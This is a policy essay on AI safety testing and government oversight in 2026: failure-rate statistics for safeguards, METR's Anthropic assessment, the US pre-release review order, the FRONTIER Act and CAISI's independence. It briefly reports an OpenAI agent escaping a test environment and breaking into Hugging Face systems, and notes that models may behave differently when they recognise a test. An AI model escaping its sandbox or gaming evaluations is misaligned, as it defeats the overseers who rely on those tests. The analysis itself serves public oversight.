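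Finally, a model can do well on a fresh and difficult test but badly at the actual job, as Epic's sepsis tool did. In 2025 METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks, and its code often passed every automated test but "very rarely passed manual review". This gap may matter less for crime, because a thief only needs code to work once and doesn't need the readability and fit with the rest of the project that a maintainer looks for. The gap can also shrink quickly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents newer data suggesting that AI had begun to speed up software developers.

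Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a larger sample does not correct for that.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose testers send 300 harmful requests to a model with its safeguards on, and it refuses all of them. Let *p* be the chance that the safeguards fail on any one request. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

A model with a failure rate *p* of 1% has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of getting through 300 trials without a failure. After a perfect result, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials.

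A test that can't show whether a model answers 0% or 1% of malicious requests may be good enough for a threat analyst who wants to know which model criminals will prefer. The difference hardly matters if a rival model answers nearly all openly malicious requests, as DeepSeek's R1-0528 did in CAISI's 2025 jailbreak tests.

A licensing authority has to consider everyone who will use the model. If people send it 100,000 harmful requests a month, a failure rate of 1% means 1,000 harmful answers a month. If the authority would tolerate only one failure in 100,000 requests, it needs to see about 300,000 trials without a failure. Testers could automate that many simple requests, but they could not have human experts try 300,000 different attacks.

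The trials also have to be independent, which is a strong assumption. Testers might write 30 variations of each of ten jailbreaks. If all the variations of a jailbreak succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten trials instead of 300, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 26%. Real attackers don't pick their requests at random either. Once one of them finds a universal jailbreak, others can use it every time, so the authority can infer little about future attacks from an average over earlier requests.

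The authority could ask for a second safeguard, such as a filter on the model's answers. Two safeguards that each fail on 1% of requests would both fail on only one request in 10,000, but again only if their failures are independent. Testers would have to look specifically for attacks that defeat both.

### What mistakes cost in each job

Testers can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a finding of danger where there is none, and a miss is a failure to find a real danger. Suppose a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, and the evidence puts the probability of danger at *q*. Acting on the evidence then makes sense when

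*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a real danger is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify action. If the two errors are equally harmful, the danger has to be more likely than not. Nobody can put exact numbers on these harms, but they clearly differ between treaty verification, release control, threat assessment and public reassurance.

| Job | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
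|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Customers wait for a useful model and its developer loses sales | A dangerous model is on the market, and nobody can recall it if the weights are public |
| Treaty verification | A country that kept its word faces accusations, sanctions or even an attack | A country secretly builds what the treaty forbids |
| Threat assessment | Organisations pay for defences earlier than they needed to | Attackers strike before defenders have prepared |
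| Public reassurance | People avoid a useful product | People trust a dangerous product, and later distrust the tester |

Threat analysts can act on fairly weak evidence, since a warning to patch software takes little effort and usually does some good even if the threat is smaller than the test suggested. But hospital staff who get an urgent warning about every new model will eventually stop reading the warnings.

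The right standard for a release gate depends on the danger. A small chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon could justify delaying its release, unlike the same chance that it will write slightly better spam. A delay also does more harm when defenders need the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Under a treaty, either a false alarm or a missed danger could lead to a conflict, so any pass mark carries that risk. Governments can reduce the harm from a false alarm by inspecting before they consider sanctions. Mistakes also matter less when a treaty body uses tests only to revise its training limits, because it can revise them again.

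Overconfidence does the most damage when governments use test results to reassure the public. If people learn that a tester wrongly called one model safe, they have reason to doubt what it told them about the others.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Tests of finished models are a poor way to measure how much AI is speeding up the development of its successors. To study this, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment.

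METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main published estimate, scores on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was quite unsure.

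Even the benchmark part of the assessment depended on inside access, because it included scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

METR found other evidence more persuasive than the benchmark scores. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, measurements from intermediate stages of development, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred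 and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

Access to private material had already made a difference. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

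That threshold matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a category for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

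A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), writing as Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

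### What access a government would need

To repeat METR's work, a government would need much more than an early copy of a model. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which covers measurements from both main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, scores for internal models, studies of how much AI speeds up staff, and forecasts for a future model. Government assessors would also need to interview the researchers, because METR and Anthropic's staff were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted data.

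If each assessment takes two and a half people eleven weeks, about a dozen people could assess five companies four times a year. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them could earn more at the companies. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A government would need similar rules for handling such conflicts.

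Legal power to investigate is harder to get. Anthropic could redact whatever was not already public, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A government office that relied on voluntary agreements would have the same problem. To avoid it, the office would need a legal right to see records, question staff and choose what to investigate. The US Congress could subpoena the material, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested.

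The British institute's access still depends on the companies. In a written answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), the Foreign Office told MPs that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment, but it didn't mention access to internal records. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) had reported in September that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR, which shows that it was willing to open its records to an evaluator it had chosen, on terms it had agreed.

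Finally, a government would have to protect the information it collected. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An office holding the training secrets of five competing companies would attract more capable thieves, including foreign intelligence services.

### Are imperfect tests better than none?

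Supporters of testing can reply that governments must decide anyway, and that without tests they would rely on company statements and guesswork. METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, supports this argument. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because the model seemed unable to do the work, based on the lack of public reports of it automating any key field and on METR's own tests, which were imperfect but better than the survey.

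The reply is strongest for threat assessment, where officials can combine a rough score with intelligence and revise their view the following month. It also works for release control if a bad result can stop a release but a good one is not enough to permit it. An authority that treated a pass as proof of safety could do worse than one with no test, because it might stop asking for other safeguards. Even good release control would not cover what happens inside a company before release. METR raised this danger in January 2025 as a reason not to rely on pre-deployment testing.

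Under a treaty, the result of an imperfect test can justify an inspection, but a good score can't show that a country has no secret models. The case for imperfect tests is weakest for public reassurance, because people may be careful with a model they know nobody has checked, and a shallow test could make them less careful without making the model any safer.

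## The US review of models before release, 2026

No American law makes a model's release depend on a government test. Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025 promising to free AI from government constraints, but by May 2026 his White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The main reason was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which UK AISI's tests had confirmed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles shared enough of his concern to help reopen contact with Anthropic.

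### From voluntary agreements to an executive order

The administration began by extending existing arrangements. On 5 May, NIST announced CAISI's agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, including in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms. CAISI could therefore test models from five large developers. Chris Fall had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as CAISI's director. Burns had left after four days in the job, reportedly under pressure.

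Some officials publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", although the order they drafted in May ruled out compulsory approval, as Tech Policy Press points out in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump had his own concerns about the policy and postponed the signing ceremony, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

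Trump worked out a compromise with Bessent and other officials on 1 June, according to a Washington Post report that Jewish World Review republished. He signed the order the next day. It was largely the same as the draft, but with 30 days instead of 90.

### What the order says

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several departments 60 days to set up two things. One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. Models above a set threshold count as "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify, but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

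The other is a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and choose those partners together with the government. The partners are meant to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

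The order gives the government a testing function without a testing institute, and it never mentions CAISI. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only consulted, and BGR notes that the May draft had left him out even of that. Involving the NSA makes sense because its hackers know which abilities would matter in a real attack, but CAISI already had the agreements with developers and two years of experience with their models.

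The order's threshold also depends only on hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at breaking into networks but could help someone design a biological virus would stay below it. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House and agreed to take part. Much of what is known about the contents comes from *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), which relied on other reports and people familiar with the process.

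By these accounts, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national-security risks. One of Nolan's sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. A mixed group of officials runs the review instead of a single agency. Models with open weights are exempt, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports. The exemption is understandable for foreign models, which Washington can download and test after release. But an American company could publish the weights of a dangerous model without review.

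Under the exemption, smaller developers that publish their models' weights avoid a review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework's text.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what remained unclear about it, including whether companies could still share their models with foreign governments. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a week before its launch, so at least some sharing has continued.

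### One model under the order

Suppose the company with the invented model, which takes over a simulated network in six of ten attempts, wants to give it to its first outside users on 1 October. While the model is still in training, the company asks the government whether the model will be covered. Officials run the classified tests, and the NSA's director decides. The company may not learn its score, because under the order officials share assessments only "as appropriate". It also can't predict the decision, because several publicly released models could do as well by late July, so its model might no longer count as state of the art.

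If the model is covered, the company can hand it over on 1 September. Officials reportedly want a version that is almost ready for launch. This lets them test the safeguards that customers will get, but leaves the company little time to fix a serious flaw. Nolan reports that the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on access by the company's staff. Those limits would reduce the risk from use inside the company, but only once the review had begun.

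On 1 October the trusted partners get access. A local power company, for example, might have the model attack a copy of its network and report any flaws it finds to a clearinghouse that the order also created. The clearinghouse, which the Treasury leads, checks the flaws and coordinates the distribution of patches. This gives defenders a head start, as the scientists who met in London in April had recommended. The order does not specify how long this stage lasts, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days.

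The order does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. Officials can ask the company to strengthen its safeguards or delay the launch, but the company can refuse. The company could also have skipped the process and released the model on 1 October without violating the order.

### Self-policing and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate accord at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the audit reports.

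Trump described this as "self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Earlier that day, he had promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". The accord's text is more open to regulation and suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

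The reported steps do not involve government testers. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without checking whether those procedures are adequate or what the company's models can do. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Self-policing can work, and OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before. But the accord gives nobody the power to make a less careful competitor do the same.

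Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that he announced the force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to the Washington Examiner. The force could settle disputes over who runs the review. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was too slow. The force can coordinate federal agencies' existing powers, but only Congress can give agencies new ones.

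As of early December, then, the review is still voluntary on paper, and the companies' new commitments depend on their own goodwill.

### Is the review a gate in practice?

Lawyers who read the executive order literally conclude that the review is not mandatory. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, points out that the order contains no penalties for companies that stay out. An article in Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

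But the government soon found other ways to influence releases. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, another new Anthropic model. Export controls legally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, but in this case the American public lost access to the models too. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" for people who had expected an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

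*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes the result as de facto licensing and says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the arrangement looked more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's.

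Arguing that licensing would be unlawful does not rebut these critics. Commerce acted under export law, so it did not need the June order to give it power over releases. OpenAI went along with a request, so a court had no formal decision to overturn.

Companies also have commercial and political reasons to cooperate. Levi and colleagues warn that those that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, another law firm's analysis, says that participation may become an industry norm. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, and the administration was trying to have the company designated a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI learned from this that it was safer to cooperate. That is plausible but hard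 to prove, because OpenAI had been giving government testers early access since 2024 and might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

The June events are strong evidence that officials can hold up a release, but weak evidence that test results determine when they do, which weakens the comparison with licensing. The classified benchmark was not due until 1 August, so the government almost certainly took both June decisions without it. Officials may have used CAISI's results, but the public record does not show this. According to Axios, Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that imposed the controls.

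The United States therefore has no release gate of the kind the scientists proposed, with a pass mark and a public authority that applies it. Instead, officials can put heavy pressure on a few large companies, which is in some ways worse. A company facing a licensing authority could at least find out what to fix and challenge a refusal in court. The Center for American Progress also raises the possibility that, under the current arrangement, a president could favour one company over another without giving reasons, though it has no example of this in model releases. It wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

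The pressure has not delayed the release of powerful models for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed later that month.

### Bills that would go further

The order could make mandatory testing easier to introduce. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the classified benchmark is the "scaffolding" that a workable mandatory system would need. Several members of Congress have proposed such a system or something close to it.

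The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes closest to full government testing. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the programme before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and the fine for violations at at least $1 million a day.

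Two more bills followed in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two days later, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It relies mainly on private verifiers.

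| | June 2026 order | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above a classified hacking threshold | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Who examines them | NSA and other agencies | Department of Energy | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Government test before release | Voluntary | Compulsory | None required |
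| Fines | None | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for most violations |

The FRONTIER Act's requirements depend on the size of the company as well as the model. Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model by the time of its release, including the results of the developer's own tests for catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and earned more than $50 million would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.

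Developers that have spent at least $10 billion in three years and earned more than $5 billion face the strictest rules. They would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report to the government at least every six months. If the invented company were this large, its verifier could question staff, read unredacted records and examine how the company used the model internally. Officials could also ask for the verifier's unredacted report. These powers would solve much of the problem seen in METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the company controlled what outsiders could see.

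The verifier would have to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is an unusual standard for a safety test. Testers can estimate how often a model completes an attack, but they cannot determine by testing how many jobs or medical discoveries would make up for a given chance of mass death. Two competent verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

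Under the FRONTIER Act, if the verifier decided that the risk was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would have to explain the factual basis for a final order in writing. This power would extend beyond release to work inside the company, but the government would bear the burden of proof. A release would go ahead unless the secretary found an imminent danger, whereas Bengio and colleagues wanted the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

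Under private verification, a developer would choose and pay the verifier that judges it, as companies do with auditors, so a strict verifier might lose customers to a lenient one. To reduce this risk, the bill would require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry. They could also lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous. The government could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. To do that well, it would need officials who understand the tests, even if others ran them.

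Sponsors support the bill for different reasons. Trahan told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Other sponsors, quoted in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), emphasise that companies would follow one national standard instead of different rules in every state. In 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws.

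The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, so he might well veto a compulsory scheme. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

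## Secrecy, independence and public trust in the US institute, 2026

Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that people can see and question its work. Hospital patients and bank customers can't test a frontier model, so they have to decide whom to believe about it, and they have reason to doubt the company that sells it. A government tester could be more believable, but in 2026 the US centre lost two directors, had to restrict what it published, and moved closer to the White House.

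### When a good test result is worth believing

Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a serious flaw. A skilled tester catches 16 of them, never raises a false alarm and publishes every result. The other 84 models get clean reports, and only four of those are flawed. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to about 5%. With a worse tester, the same clean report is worth much less:

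| Tester | Flawed models among those with a clean report | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, reports everything honestly | 4 of 84 | 5% |
| Skilled, but clears half the flawed models it catches | 12 of 92 | 13% |
| Honest, but catches only 5 of the 20 | 15 of 95 | 16% |
| Clears every model | 20 of 100 | 20% |

A testing body that clears every model gives the public no information, however expert its staff are, so people need to see it report bad news sometimes.

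A tester could also publish only the clean reports. Those would still be reliable, but customers couldn't tell the 16 models that failed from models that nobody had tested. If the tester announces in advance which models it will examine, people can at least notice a missing report.

Trust in a tester is earned if it would fall when the testing got worse. Someone who feels safer because a minister sounded confident is only comforted, since they would feel just as safe if the tests were worthless. A tester who earns trust may well make people trust some products less.

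### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the government carried out President Trump's executive order of the previous week. Officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

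The Commerce Department had already made the centre's work harder to follow. In May it removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The centre has continued to publish some work since the June instruction, so the Associated Press's report in November that it had "stopped publishing its research" was too broad. NIST lists three assessments of Chinese models published after the instruction, the last on GLM-5.3 in September. Since then the centre has published guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on uplift studies that is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

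CAISI seems to have stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about this in August. Khanna (2026) pointed out that Trump's own AI Action Plan had told the centre to study the subject and publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

The June instruction removed less information about American models, because the centre had not listed a separate report on one since 2024. Even the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July mostly describes American models as a group. NIST compares Kimi K3's progress through the simulated network with an average of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which it does not name. Customers of American companies therefore can't compare the products they use.

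Some secrecy is justified, because criminals could learn a new attack from a detailed report and companies share unreleased models in confidence. But a score usually reveals much less than a method, and a criminal could learn more from a report on which downloadable Chinese model is best at hacking than from a score for a closed American one. The need to protect companies' secrets explains what CAISI published after June better than fear of helping attackers does.

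Republicans objected to the restrictions too. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings would help other researchers and make the United States more competitive, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

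### Two directors gone by July

Accounts differ on how Collin Burns lost the director's job in April. The Commerce Department told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that it had chosen someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign. Transformer says the White House intervened four days into his tenure, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, his former employer.

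A director who used to work for Anthropic has a possible conflict of interest when the centre tests Anthropic's models or those of its competitors. The usual remedy is to have someone else decide those cases. Removing a director because the president's staff dislike a company creates a worse problem, since the next director may hesitate to report anything in that company's favour.

His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term. In May he called independent measurement "essential" to understanding frontier AI, the Miami Herald reported. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. By 8 November the centre still had no permanent director. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only on 30 June,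 was also running the centre.

None of this proves that anyone changed a test result. Transformer's sources said the centre kept testing models and that its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But an acting director who already runs a large agency has little time to defend an unwelcome finding.

### Questions from Congress

On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials asking for explanations of the export controls that had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from all users in June. According to the letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), the government first cited an undisclosed security concern and later called it a narrow jailbreak finding. The government lifted the controls completely after 18 days.

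Ordinary users saw a product go offline and return, but no test result that could explain either decision. They couldn't tell whether the government had protected them from a serious danger or overreacted to a small one. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, according to Transformer, but its findings apparently had little influence.

The senators asked what standards the government used, what role CAISI played, whether independent experts could help set up the tests, and how a company could challenge a decision. They warned that American customers and allies who can't predict when a model will become unavailable may switch to Chinese models. Someone with no interest in public reassurance could accept this commercial argument for openness.

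Ten days later, Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask why the two directors had left, why the agreements had disappeared from the website and why CAISI could not publish its assessments. He cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. Those reports conflict with the department's account of Fall's departure.

### A new name and a line to the White House

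By late October the centre had become CAISSI, its third name in three years. The change followed Trump's decision to call AI "super intelligence", a label that Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes as part of an effort to change the technology's image. The tests are the same as before, so any reassurance people take from the new label doesn't reflect a change in testing.

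The centre's instructions are a bigger obstacle to trust than its name. When Lutnick created CAISI in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The centre's NIST page also lists opposing burdensome foreign rules on American technology among its jobs. A car safety agency that also had to promote car exports would face similar doubts, even if its engineers were excellent.

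In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous. The White House did not answer the reporters' specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that political staff might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry.

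Others thought that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June support this view. A group of presidential advisers and business leaders argued over whether the public could use Mythos and Fable, while the government's own testers were barely involved. If the president's staff knew and consulted the testers, their views might at least be heard. The Institute for Progress wants the centre to have high-level access for similar reasons.

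That case is strong for advising the president but weaker for reassuring the public, because citizens don't learn what the testers found when the centre uses its influence in private. An informal arrangement is also worse than an official one, because there may be no record of who asked for a change to a report. If the White House wants to hear from the centre directly, it could do so openly and let the centre publish its findings without asking permission.

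Congress could protect the centre by writing its duties into law, as the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would. But the Pentagon's weapons-testing office shows that a legal mandate may not be enough. Congress put that office in charge of live-fire tests in 1986, after allegations that the Army had misled lawmakers about how well its Bradley armoured vehicle performed. Forty years later the Pentagon ended its public reports on weapons tests, as Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes. To make an AI tester trustworthy, a law would have to require public reports as well as create the office.

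### DualChem and the British reports

Some new results from the centre's work are still public. On 28 October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISSI. Its 600 questions concern knowledge that people could use for good or harm, such as how to make a particular substance. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Earlier benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

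Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A high score is not necessarily good, because a model that is more useful to an honest chemist may also be more useful to a poisoner. The safeguard results were clearly bad. Models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they answered most questions even after recognising the potential for misuse. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

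In DualChem, therefore, the centre's partner reported bad news. But FedScoop's account gives results for models in general, so it wouldn't help a school choose between two chatbots. Scale also announced the results itself. It builds testing systems for governments and businesses, which gives it a reason to show that more testing is needed. It also keeps the questions private, so outsiders have to trust the people who wrote them and marked the answers.

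UK AISI publishes much more about individual American models than CAISI does. It has released results for named Anthropic and OpenAI models, including the finding that two OpenAI models solved its hardest hacking test. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out, but readers can't credit it for those.

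The British institute, AISI, also announced that it intended to test Kimi K3 once the weights were public, so readers would know to look for the result. It promised to test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But AISI kept most of its results from the public until December 2025.

UK AISI is at least as close to political power as the American centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The British example suggests that a tester can work closely with a head of government and still publish results that embarrass powerful companies, but it doesn't show that the institute could publish something that embarrassed the prime minister.

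### What opinion surveys can and cannot show

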